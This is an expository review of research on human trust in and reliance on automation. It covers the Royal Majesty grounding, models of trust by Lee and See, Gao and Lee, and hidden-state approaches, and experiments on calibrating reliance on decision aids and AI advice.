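| The GPS receiver's display | The receiver had lost the satellites | Officers copied down the coordinates but testified that they did not see "SOL" or "DR" |
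| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The ship's true position | The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| The depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The ship was not entering the lanes | The chief officer apparently mistook another buoy on the radar for it, and glare kept him from confirming it by eye |
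| The next buoy in the lanes | The ship was not in the lanes | The second officer did not see it but told the master that he had |
| Radar at a range of 12 miles | Nantucket Island | The second officer had the radar set to 6 miles |
| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights, then of blue and white water ahead | Land and shoals nearby | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |

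The chief officer said he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17.00 and 18.00 and that they differed by about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the ship must have been well over ten miles off course by then and investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

It gave the probable cause as the officers' "overreliance" on the bridge system's automated features, the cruise line's poor training, flaws in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act when several cues indicated that the ship was off course. It also blamed inadequate international standards for training and equipment.

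### Inferring trust from a failure to check

Good evidence shows that the officers relied too much on the automation. Lee and See go further, using the grounding to illustrate that people may trust automation when they shouldn't. These officers may have done so, but nobody measured their trust before the accident.

The usual explanation for why the officers did not check their position is circular. Investigators infer from the missed check that the officers trusted the GPS too much, then use that trust to explain the missed check. Anyone who reasons this way will find too much trust in every accident where someone missed a check, including those where the real reason was ignorance, laziness or a badly placed display.

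There were several such reasons on the Royal Majesty. The officers had to leave the console to see the GPS receiver, company instructions did not require them to compare GPS with Loran-C, and they seem to have known little about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, objects that the investigators concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". On this view, the main problem was poor seamanship, and an officer who ignores white water ahead might have done the same on a ship with no GPS. The objection is somewhat unfair, since the investigators' report criticises the officers' watchkeeping at length, but the missed checks fit either explanation.

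The officers' testimony provides some independent evidence of trust. The second officer said he had reported seeing the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and the officers' statements suggested that they considered the GPS better than the ship's other position instruments. But they testified after the accident, when an officer might rather blame the GPS than say he had neglected his duties. The NTSB concluded only that the officers "may have believed" the GPS was reliable enough to make cross-checks unnecessary.

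Even reliable testimony from one ship would not show that trust caused it to run aground. Suppose investigators examine ten groundings and find that the officers trusted the GPS in nine. If nine in ten officers on all ships trust it, trust was no more common on the ships that ran aground than on the rest. To learn whether trust raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how much officers trusted the GPS on ships where they did cross-check it, and accident investigators rarely have a reason to visit those ships.

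It is also unclear which piece of equipment the officers trusted too much. They had often seen the GPS give unreliable positions for a few minutes, and the position alarm had usually sounded when it did. They had therefore learned to treat the alarm's silence as a sign that the position was reliable, which is what alarm researchers mean by reliance. Their experience supported this, but they had not encountered a fault that the alarm could not detect. More scepticism about the GPS would have helped only if it had led them to check something other than the alarm.

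The accident also does not independently confirm the laboratory research. To explain why the officers monitored the equipment badly, the NTSB cited experiments, including the 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, whose interpretation as evidence of complacency is disputed. If researchers cite the accident as a real example of what those experiments found, they are partly citing the experiments again.

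### When people are not free to refuse

In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, an operator who lost trust in a controller could switch to manual control. Operators at work may not have that choice. Suppose a dairy requires its operators to keep every pump on automatic. Their trust ratings might range from 2 to 9, but they would all use the controllers 100 per cent of the time. Trust cannot predict use under this rule because use does not vary, though it might predict use very well if the dairy dropped the rule.

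Rules can also create a correlation between trust and use where trust has no influence. Suppose a company buys excellent controllers for one dairy and requires operators to use them, while its other dairy has poor controllers that operators are free not to use. Trust and use will both be higher at the first dairy. A researcher who combines the data may conclude that trust increases use, although the rule completely determines use at the first dairy.

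The master of the Royal Majesty required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they did so using coordinates from the GPS. The chart therefore agreed with the electronic map even when both were wrong. A researcher who counted these plots as checks would have mistaken obedience to a rule for healthy scepticism.

Signallers who turn ARS off completely generally do so during extreme disruption, when they are presumably busiest. They consider it bad at handling disrupted services, and a poor decision by ARS gives them another problem to sort out. By contrast, Riley's model suggests that a busy operator will hand more work to automation, and some experiments support this. The effect of workload on use is harder to predict in the field than in theory, because automation relieves a busy operator only if correcting its mistakes takes less effort than doing the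 work by hand.

People who have to use a system they distrust can still act on that distrust. For example, an analyst who must take her figures from a company database may keep her own records and repeat the calculations by hand before she puts them in a report. She would appear in the usage log as a regular user. When use is compulsory, researchers therefore learn more by recording how often people double-check, override or work around the automation, as the rail study did with interventions.

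A change in the rules would provide a better test. If the dairy announced that automatic control would become optional next month, a researcher could collect trust and self-confidence ratings before the change and then see who switched to manual control. Because everyone had used the automation equally until then, differences in earlier use could not explain differences in trust. Operators with more manual skill might still trust the automation less and switch sooner, so the researcher would also need to measure skill.

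## Later models that place trust in a feedback loop

Trust affects use, and use in turn affects trust because an operator learns about automation mainly by using it. Several models published after 2000 describe this cycle and so treat trust as both a result and a cause.

### From information to reliance and back

In the best-known of these models, from Lee and See's 2004 review, the operator's beliefs affect her trust, which affects her intention to rely on the automation and then her actual reliance. Relying on the automation gives her new information, which changes her beliefs and so completes the loop.

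This information concerns performance, process and purpose, the three grounds for trust that Chancey and Handley asked about. For the pump controller, the information might be a month of flow readings, the rule that sets the pump's speed, and a note in the manual that the controller is meant for milk, not cream.

People also reason from one kind of information to another. An operator who has watched the controller hold the flow steady for a month may infer that its rule is sound, and one who has studied the rule can guess how it will cope with thicker milk. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences clash with what the operator sees. They also expect trust to be more robust when it rests on several kinds of information instead of one. If an operator knows only that the controller has never failed, its first failure removes her only reason for trusting it. If she also understands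 the rule, she may see that a blocked filter caused the failure. The studies they cite for this are mostly about trust between people, so for machines it remains largely a prediction.

Lee and See argue that trust develops from whatever information a person has, rather than in stages as Muir proposed. A new machine often comes with a manual but no track record, so early trust may rest on the machine's purpose. Lee and See used this to explain why Muir and Moray had found faith to be the best early predictor of trust. The replications did not find that pattern, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

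Information can affect trust through three routes. In the analytic route, the operator weighs evidence and estimates the likelihood and consequences of a failure. In the analogical route, she puts the controller in a category, perhaps because it is the same make as one that worked well for her or because a colleague recommended it. In the affective route, she reacts emotionally, for example with alarm when the pump suddenly surges.

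Lee and See consider feeling the most powerful of the three, and think it influences analysis more than analysis influences it. Part of their evidence comes from gambling experiments by Bechara and colleagues. Healthy people showed a skin response before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could recognise them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. This is good evidence that feelings can guide decisions under uncertainty, but the experiments didn't test decisions about whether to use a machine. Schwark and Rice came closer to the subject with their smoke detector experiments, although they had trouble separating liking from trust.

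An operator's intention to use automation depends on workload, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence as well as trust. Kantowitz and colleagues (1997) found that errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who were in a familiar city and confident of finding their own way than among drivers in an unfamiliar city.

Lee and See sum up this part of the model by writing that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". This claim is hard to refute on its own, because whenever trust fails to predict use, the failure can be blamed on some other influence. Their account of when trust should matter makes the claim testable. They expect trust to influence reliance when automation is complex and imperfect, and when circumstances change unexpectedly, because people then cannot work out the best choice. An operator's trust should therefore predict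 her use of an opaque scheduling program better than her use of a simple thermostat.

Because relying on automation gives operators information about it, small differences in trust can become large ones. For example, two operators might start with nearly the same trust in identical, good controllers. One trusts the controller just enough to turn it on, sees it work, and trusts it more. The other trusts it slightly too little, stays on manual and learns nothing about it. After a month, their trust and use differ greatly. Lee and See suggest that this process may explain why people differ so much, and why some settle into fully automatic or fully manual control. They also cite an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) in which automation that was unreliable at first left people with lower trust and reliance even after it improved.

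### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match a system's capability: calibration, resolution and specificity. Muir had recommended calibration in 1987.

Suppose that a camera system identifies ships at a harbour entrance. It is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. Two harbour officers, Ana and Ben, have different expectations of it:

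| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often the system is right | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| How often Ana expects it to be right | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| How often Ben expects it to be right | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

On average, Ana's trust is almost perfectly calibrated, while Ben expects slightly too little. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Ana's trust has no resolution, because she expects the same performance in both kinds of weather. Ben's expectation falls by 35 percentage points when the system's accuracy falls by the same amount.

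Resolution matters here because the officers have to decide when to use the system. Suppose each officer would identify 75 per cent of ships without it in any weather. Ana expects 78 per cent from the system, so she always uses it and gets 77.5 per cent right. Ben uses it in clear weather, which is half the time, and gets 95 per cent right. In fog he identifies the ships himself and gets 75 per cent right, so he averages 85 per cent. He makes better decisions than Ana even though his expectations are worse than hers on average.

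Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Suppose the system also measures ships' speeds by radar, which fog doesn't affect. If Ben stops believing the speeds when fog comes in, his trust has low functional specificity, because he has let his doubts about one function spread to another. If the fog arrives at ten o'clock and he goes on trusting the identifications until noon, his trust has low temporal specificity, and he will use the system for two hours when he should not.

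These distinctions can change which system a designer should choose. Lee and See point out that the best-performing automation may be so complex that people can't tell when to trust it, and that simpler, less capable automation may be the better choice. For example, a simpler camera system might be right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, but display a plain warning whenever its view is poor. On its own it averages 70 per cent, worse than the first system. But with the warning, even Ana would know to do the work herself in fog, and she would get 82.5 per cent right instead of 77.5.

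People may differ in how well they tell such situations apart. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. One possible explanation, Lee and See suggest, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what automation can do. They call for further research, which is needed because the experiment with 40 undergraduates that MITRE described found that high scorers monitored worse.

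Measurement is usually harder than in the harbour example, where the officers state their expectations as percentages. Most researchers have only ratings, and they cannot tell whether a rating of 5.5 out of 7 is too high or too low for a system that is right 78 per cent of the time unless they can convert one scale into the other. Resolution is easier to check, because a researcher can see whether a rating changes when the system's capability does.

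### Three layers of trust

*Trust in automation: integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) organised the causes of trust differently, by dividing trust into three layers. It reviewed 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, which contained 127 eligible studies.

| Layer | Where it comes from | An operator's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
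| Dispositional trust | Lasting characteristics of the person, such as culture, age and personality | She has always been wary of machines |
| Situational trust | The task and its risks, and the person's state at the time, such as her mood or self-confidence | She is new to this pump and unsure of running it by hand |
| Learned trust | What she knew of the system beforehand, and what she has seen of its performance since | The controller has spoiled two batches this month |

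In this scheme, the items in the middle column are causes of trust. Other influences, such as a lack of time, affect reliance without changing trust, and a heavy workload may affect both. Hoff and Bashir also discuss conditions that strengthen or weaken the relationship between trust and reliance, including operators' freedom to decide for themselves.

The layers help explain why operators with identical controllers may trust them differently. An engineer can change learned trust by improving or explaining the controller, but can do little about an operator's dispositional trust except allow for it.

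The review is weaker evidence that trust affects use than its size implies, because not all of its 127 studies tested that link. To be eligible, a study had to measure the relationship between another variable and either trust or "a trust-related behavior", so a study could qualify by recording only whether people followed an aid's advice, without measuring trust.

### Gao and Lee's equations

Neither review specifies how quickly trust changes or how low it must fall before an operator switches to manual control. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) turned the cycle into equations that a computer can run. They extended decision field theory, which describes how a person's preference between two options builds up over time until it is strong enough for her to choose.

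The operator begins with a belief about what the automation can do. When she can see how it is performing, she updates her belief at each step:

beliefₜ = beliefₜ₋₁ + (capabilityₜ₋₁ − beliefₜ₋₁) / b

The number b reflects how clearly the display shows the automation's capability. If b is 1, her belief matches the capability of the previous step exactly. If b is 100, she hardly notices a change. Her belief then feeds into her trust:

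trustₜ = (1 − s) trustₜ₋₁ + s · beliefₜ + random noise

Trust changes slowly when s is small and follows the operator's belief closely when s is large. An equation of the same form relates her self-confidence to her belief about her own manual control. Her preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence, as in Lee and Moray's earlier model. She switches to manual only if her preference falls below −θ, and back to automatic only if it rises above θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

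In an invented example without noise, b is 2, s is 0.5, θ is 0.2 and the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6. She therefore switches to manual when her trust falls below 0.4 and returns to automatic when it rises above 0.8. A fault cuts the controller's capability from 1 to 0.2, and a technician repairs the controller just after step 4. The operator can see how well the controller would do even when she isn't using it.

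| Step | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Manual |
| 5 (after the repair) | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.11 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | +0.05 | Manual |
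| 7 | 0.91 | 0.78 | +0.18 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.27 | Automatic |

In this example, trust completely determines the operator's use of the automation, given her self-confidence and the mode she was already in. Yet she is on automatic at step 3 with a trust of 0.45 and on manual at step 7 with a trust of 0.78, so comparing only those two moments would suggest that more trust goes with less use. Thresholds like these could be one reason why studies so often find weak correlations between trust and use.

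A real pump controller is harder to observe while it is switched off. Gao and Lee assume that when an operator can't see how automation performs, her belief about its capability drifts back towards her initial belief. If this operator had expected a capability of 0.5 before using the controller, her trust would settle at 0.5 and she would stay on manual control indefinitely, despite the repair. If she had expected 0.9, she would eventually try the controller again, even if nobody had repaired it.

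To test the model, Gao and Lee used data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual control. Some participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Gao and Lee used the model to simulate 100 operators over 28 four-minute trials, and compared them with the participants on how many used automatic control and for how much of each trial. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

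The thresholds were essential to this result. Participants tended to spend either all or none of a trial on automatic. With θ at zero, the simulated operators kept switching, and in one condition the fit fell from 79 to 6 per cent. With a very high θ, they hardly ever switched, and the fit fell to 4 per cent.

The inertia of trust mattered much less. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5, partly because an earlier study had found a similar value. When they set it to 1, the model still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the same condition. With s at 1, trust is just the operator's current belief about the automation plus random noise. The choices of these 24 people therefore provide little evidence that trust is more than perceived capability. Wiczorek and Manzey's alarm experiment had the same difficulty.

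The researchers fitted several parameters to these same data, which makes a high percentage easier to reach than it would be when predicting the behaviour of new operators.

### Trust as a hidden state

Other researchers treat trust as a hidden state that they have to infer from behaviour. In the simplest version, trust is either high or low. One set of probabilities describes how likely trust is to change after each action the system takes, and another describes how likely the person is to rely on the system at each level of trust. The model therefore includes trust both as a result of what the system does and as a cause of the person's reliance on it.

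Suppose a pump operator's trust is high with probability 0.7. She leaves the pump on automatic with probability 0.9 if her trust is high and 0.4 if it is low. The probability that she uses automatic control is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The controller then makes an error. After an error, high trust stays high with a probability of 0.6, and low trust becomes high with a probability of 0.1. The new chance that her trust is high is:

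0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The chance that she will use automatic control next time drops to 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.625. If she stays on automatic, a researcher can use Bayes' rule to raise his estimated probability that her trust is high to 0.405 / 0.625, or about 65 per cent. If she switches to manual, it falls to 12 per cent.

Researchers estimate the real probabilities from experiments. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time in easy trials and 75 per cent in hard ones, where obstacles were in the way. Sometimes it asked the supervisor to do the job by remote control. Otherwise, the supervisor could either let it try or interrupt it and take over. The researchers used data from 33 people,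 who each completed 71 trials, after excluding 6 others for inattention or not following instructions.

| What the robot did | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust became low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded in an easy trial | 0 | 0 |
| Failed in an easy trial | 0 | 0.71 |
| Asked for help in an easy trial | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeded in a hard trial | 0.64 | 0 |
| Failed in a hard trial | 0.12 | 0.33 |
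| Asked for help in a hard trial | 0.13 | 0 |

Most of these estimates are plausible. Failing at an easy job damages trust more than failing at a hard one, and only success at a hard job does much to restore it. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help in a hard trial may repair trust, because it makes the robot seem cautious. The evidence for this is very weak, since the estimate of 0.13 has a reported uncertainty of 0.17 and is almost the same as the estimate for failing at the job.

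In hard trials, the probability that supervisors let the robot try was 0.94 when their trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. In easy trials, the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.97, so trust made almost no difference. These results agree with Lee and See's view that trust matters most when the outcome is uncertain.

### What a good fit does not prove

The researchers build the effect of trust on reliance into the model before they fit it, so neither of these two sets of probabilities tests whether that effect exists. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) "assume a causal relationship of trust affecting compliance". They also assume that trust affects only compliance and that workload affects only response time, which lets them estimate the two parts of the model separately.

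In their experiment, people searched buildings for gunmen and decided whether to follow a robot's advice about armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but a gunman inside added 20 seconds for someone in light armour. Light armour was therefore faster on average when the chance of a gunman was below 20 per cent. A participant could follow the robot's advice simply to finish sooner, after noticing how often it was right. The fitted model would still describe her as moving between low and high trust.

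The fitting procedure also defines the states so that they best explain behaviour. In the grocery experiment, the algorithm fitted two states to the pattern of supervisors' interruptions, so unsurprisingly they interrupted more in one state than in the other. The researchers called the state with more interruptions "low trust", but changes in self-confidence, fatigue or perceived reliability might produce much the same pattern.

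Mangalindan and colleagues compared their model's estimates of trust with supervisors' own trust ratings, given on an 11-point scale after the robot cleared each shelf. They did not use these ratings to fit the model. The median estimated chance of high trust rose with the ratings, which supports calling the estimated state "trust". But the estimates and the ratings both depend on the robot's successes and failures, so they would rise and fall together even if trust had no effect on whether supervisors interrupted.

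A model with no separate trust mechanism can also match people's choices. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) describe one, a simulation of memory, in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. In the task they modelled, people searched an aerial image for a target and chose between help from an automated assistant, which gave a cue at once but was right 70 per cent of the time, and a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds.

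The simulated person stores each experience as a situation, a choice and a result. When she has to choose again, she recalls similar experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and picks the option she expects to turn out best. Suppose the weight of an experience is one divided by the square root of how many trials ago it happened. If the assistant was right 16 trials ago and 4 trials ago but wrong on the last trial, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. She then expects the assistant to be right 0.75 / 1.75, or 43 per cent, of the time, although it was right on two of the three trials.

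This expectation recovers gradually as the failure gets older and new successes accumulate, much as trust does in Gao and Lee's equations. Lebiere and colleagues report that the simulation matched people's decisions about which help to use, and that its expectations resembled their ratings of the assistant's reliability. They argue that calibrating trust requires only ordinary learning and memory. In Lee and See's terms, the simulated expectation is a belief, though one could argue that it is trust. The simulation goes directly from this belief to reliance, without an attitude in between.

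Hidden-state models can be useful even if these doubts are justified. Mangalindan and colleagues used theirs to decide when the robot should ask for help. In hard trials, it asked unless the estimated chance of high trust was above about 73 per cent. In a second experiment, 18 people reached a median score of 84 with this robot and 69 with one that never asked. That is a practical success, but the robots differed both in whether they took trust into account and in how often they asked for help. A fairer test would include a robot that asked just as often, but at random.

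### Whether calibration is a broad enough goal

In most of these models, a person adjusts to automation. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that this view is too narrow for increasingly capable automation, which people can also influence. Lee also co-wrote Lee and See, so the argument partly revises his own earlier work. In their view, the goal is to "support a process of trusting through automation responsivity", rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. Responsivity is, roughly, how well automation adjusts to the person and the situation.

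Suppose a program schedules the pumps in a dairy to maximise output, and the operator knows exactly how often it succeeds. She wants to stop a pump at noon to clean it, but the program has scheduled it to run. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help her because her goal conflicts with the program's. A more responsive program would let her explain what she needs, suggest cleaning the pump at one o'clock instead, and take her answer into account.

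Chiou and Lee's framework has four concepts: situation, semiotics, sequence and strategy. In the dairy, the situation includes how far the operator and the program depend on each other and where their goals conflict. Semiotics covers the signals the two exchange and what each signal means to the recipient. Sequence is the order of their exchanges, which matters because a refusal means more after three earlier refusals. Strategy is how each side chooses its actions based on what the other is likely to do.

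Chiou and Lee are more persuasive when they argue that calibration leaves out cooperation than when they suggest that it need not be the goal. If the program in the example agrees to clean the pump at one o'clock, the operator still has to judge whether it will, and she may trust it too much or too little. Calibration is therefore still necessary, although she now has to judge the program's response to her as well as its output. Responsivity can also go too far, since a program that accepted every request would spoil milk whenever an operator asked for something unsafe.

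Other researchers have kept calibration as their aim. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed ways of improving it and found that the main difficulty was often measurement, which limited what researchers could conclude about whether an intervention had worked. On this view, researchers should improve their measures before changing their goal. Measurement is at least as much of a problem for responsivity, because researchers can compare a person's expectation with a system's accuracy but have no equally obvious standard for a good exchange between person and system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, which covers medical and other risky decisions, also treats the calibration of trust in AI as a central problem.

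In a later paper, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) defends using several definitions of trust side by side. She compares the difficulty of defining trust with that of defining "automation failure", a term that becomes harder to apply as the system under study grows to include people and organisations. With several definitions, researchers could keep using calibration for a single pump controller and study responsivity in a program that negotiates with its operators. But two experiments on "trust" may then measure different things, as has already happened with the questionnaires.

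## Experiments on matching reliance to what a system can do

Most attempts to calibrate trust give people more information about a system, such as confidence ratings for its advice or the causes of its failures. This information could change trust, reliance, both or neither. Either could change for the worse, so experimenters need to compare both with what the system can do.

### Showing pilots how sure an aid is

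A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time can't tell whether it is right at the moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether displaying the aid's confidence helps. Confidence here means a continually updated estimate of how well the aid can perform in the current conditions. The aid was a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence.

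The pilots who saw updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The display therefore changed both what pilots did and what they believed about the aid. McGuirl and Sarter count the change in belief as better calibrated trust, although Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, distinct from beliefs such as an estimate of accuracy. The better estimates also may not explain the safer flying, because a pilot could respond to each change in the display without working out how often the aid was right overall.

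Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of these pilots followed a crude rule of rejecting the aid's advice whenever its confidence was low. But low confidence means only that the advice is less likely to be right than usual. If there are two possible actions and low-confidence advice is right 60 per cent of the time, a pilot who always rejects it will be right only 40 per cent of the time.

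Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment found no overall benefit from confidence information. In it, 131 students each planned 200 missions for unmanned vehicles, choosing between two plans with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, the program also labelled its recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On missions where the label was "somewhat", these students rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones. On average, they were no more accurate than the other students and trusted the program no more or less.

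The experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much of the program's reasoning the display showed. For half of the missions, students could see how the program had made its calculations, along with its predictions of how conditions such as the weather would affect each plan. This made them faster and better at judging when to accept its advice, and they trusted it more. But, as with Dzindolet's explanations of an aid's errors, the extra information could have affected reliance directly rather than through trust.

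### Preparing drivers for a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues (2019), who describe trust as a mediator, measured trust repeatedly in two driving-simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while riding in a self-driving car on a motorway. After each overtaking manoeuvre, they rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a shortened version of Jian's scale. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, gave a warning and stopped at the roadside.

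The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation beforehand would protect trust. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode.

| Group | Trust before the malfunction | Trust just after | Trust at the next rating |
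| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

(The first row gives ratings from the same points in the drive.)

A malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, but trust recovered almost at once. When people had an explanation, trust hardly fell. Learning about possible malfunctions did not significantly lower people's trust before the drive, which should reassure manufacturers who worry that honest instructions will put customers off.

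The evidence that the explanation kept trust from falling is weaker than Kraus and colleagues suggest. Trust fell significantly in the group of 11 without an explanation and not in the group of 12 with one, but this does not show that the two changes differed. The group with the explanation had also practised an emergency stop. Practice alone probably does not explain the result, because everyone in the first experiment had practised one without an explanation and their trust still fell.

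It is also unclear whether steadier trust was better calibrated. Someone who already expects reflections to stop the car learns little when one does, so she has no reason to change how much she trusts it. But her rating of 5.7 may have been too high from the start, and the researchers did not measure the car's capability on the same scale.

The same difficulty applies to their results for take-over requests, in which the car reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take control. The first request lowered trust briefly. After a second request at the end of the drive, trust fell from 5.99 to 5.50 in the malfunction group and from 5.72 to 5.02 in the other, and was still that low at the last rating. Yet a car that detects its limits is safer than one that drives on regardless, so drivers may have lost some trust that the car deserved.

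These experiments tested only how system characteristics affect trust. Participants could take control at any time, but the researchers analysed their ratings and not their driving. They recommended that later studies also measure behaviour.

### Scoring reliance without asking about trust

Researchers who study advice from AI often score people's decisions directly. A common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and the simplest score is how often a person does each. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) objected in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this score gives people credit for following advice that merely agreed with what they already thought.

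They therefore have people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They ignore every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

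relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

In an invented example, a dairy technician classifies 40 milk samples as clean or contaminated, sees how a program classified each one, and then classifies them again.

| Her first decision | Program's advice | Number of samples | Final decisions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
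| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 70 per cent (7/10), and her relative self-reliance is 75 per cent (6/8). Her simpler score would be 90 per cent, because she followed 27 of the 30 right recommendations, but she would have got 20 of those right without help. She ends with 33 right decisions, compared with 28 on her own and 30 for the program alone.

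Neither ratio means much without the other. If she always followed the program, her relative AI reliance would be 100 per cent and her relative self-reliance zero. If she followed it in 60 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random, the ratios would be about 60 and 40 per cent. Any strategy that ignores whether the advice is right gives ratios that add up to about 100 per cent. Hers add up to 145 per cent, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

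Her ratios depend on only 18 of the 40 samples, so a single different decision would change her relative self-reliance by 12.5 percentage points. The scores also may not apply to a technician who sees the program's verdict first, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues discuss a case from Wang and colleagues in which automation is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues consider it appropriate for the person to rely on the automation every time, but the person would then score zero for relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect the errors, people should follow whichever of the two is better on average. They designed their ratios for tasks in which the errors follow a pattern that people might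 recognise.

In such tasks, two ratios can reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported an experiment in which explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on the case's features. But they reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, ranging from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the increase and from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the reduction. The examples probably had both effects because they made the advice more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong.

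### Trust and reliance in recent studies of AI advice

Reliance scores don't show whether a person's trust is related to their choices. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined this by comparing participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust, beliefs and intentions with what they did. The reported statistics imply a sample of about 210 people.

People with higher questionnaire scores followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. The scores were more weakly correlated (0.26) with how often people used the AI's explanations to make their decisions. People who made more use of the underlying evidence had lower scores.

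The first correlation is well above Patton's average of 0.15 for trust and dependence, perhaps because questions about intentions overlap with use. The result for evidence is more informative because it shows that "using" a system can mean different things. Someone who doubts the advice may check the evidence behind it, or may start to doubt the advice after checking. Either way, researchers who counted all use of the system's output as reliance would be combining behaviours that go with high trust and others that go with low trust.

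A correlation with following advice also does not show whether people followed correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scored reliance by whether the advice was correct. The AI combined several kinds of data, and participants saw either one overall recommendation or separate advice for each kind. Explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the overall recommendation and 3.8 with the separate advice.

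The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people judge the advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Scores for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow more advice and most of it is right. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and an explanation makes people follow 5 more recommendations in every 100, about 4 of the extra ones will be right and 1 wrong. Appropriate reliance then rises by 3 points, although people have not become better at spotting errors.

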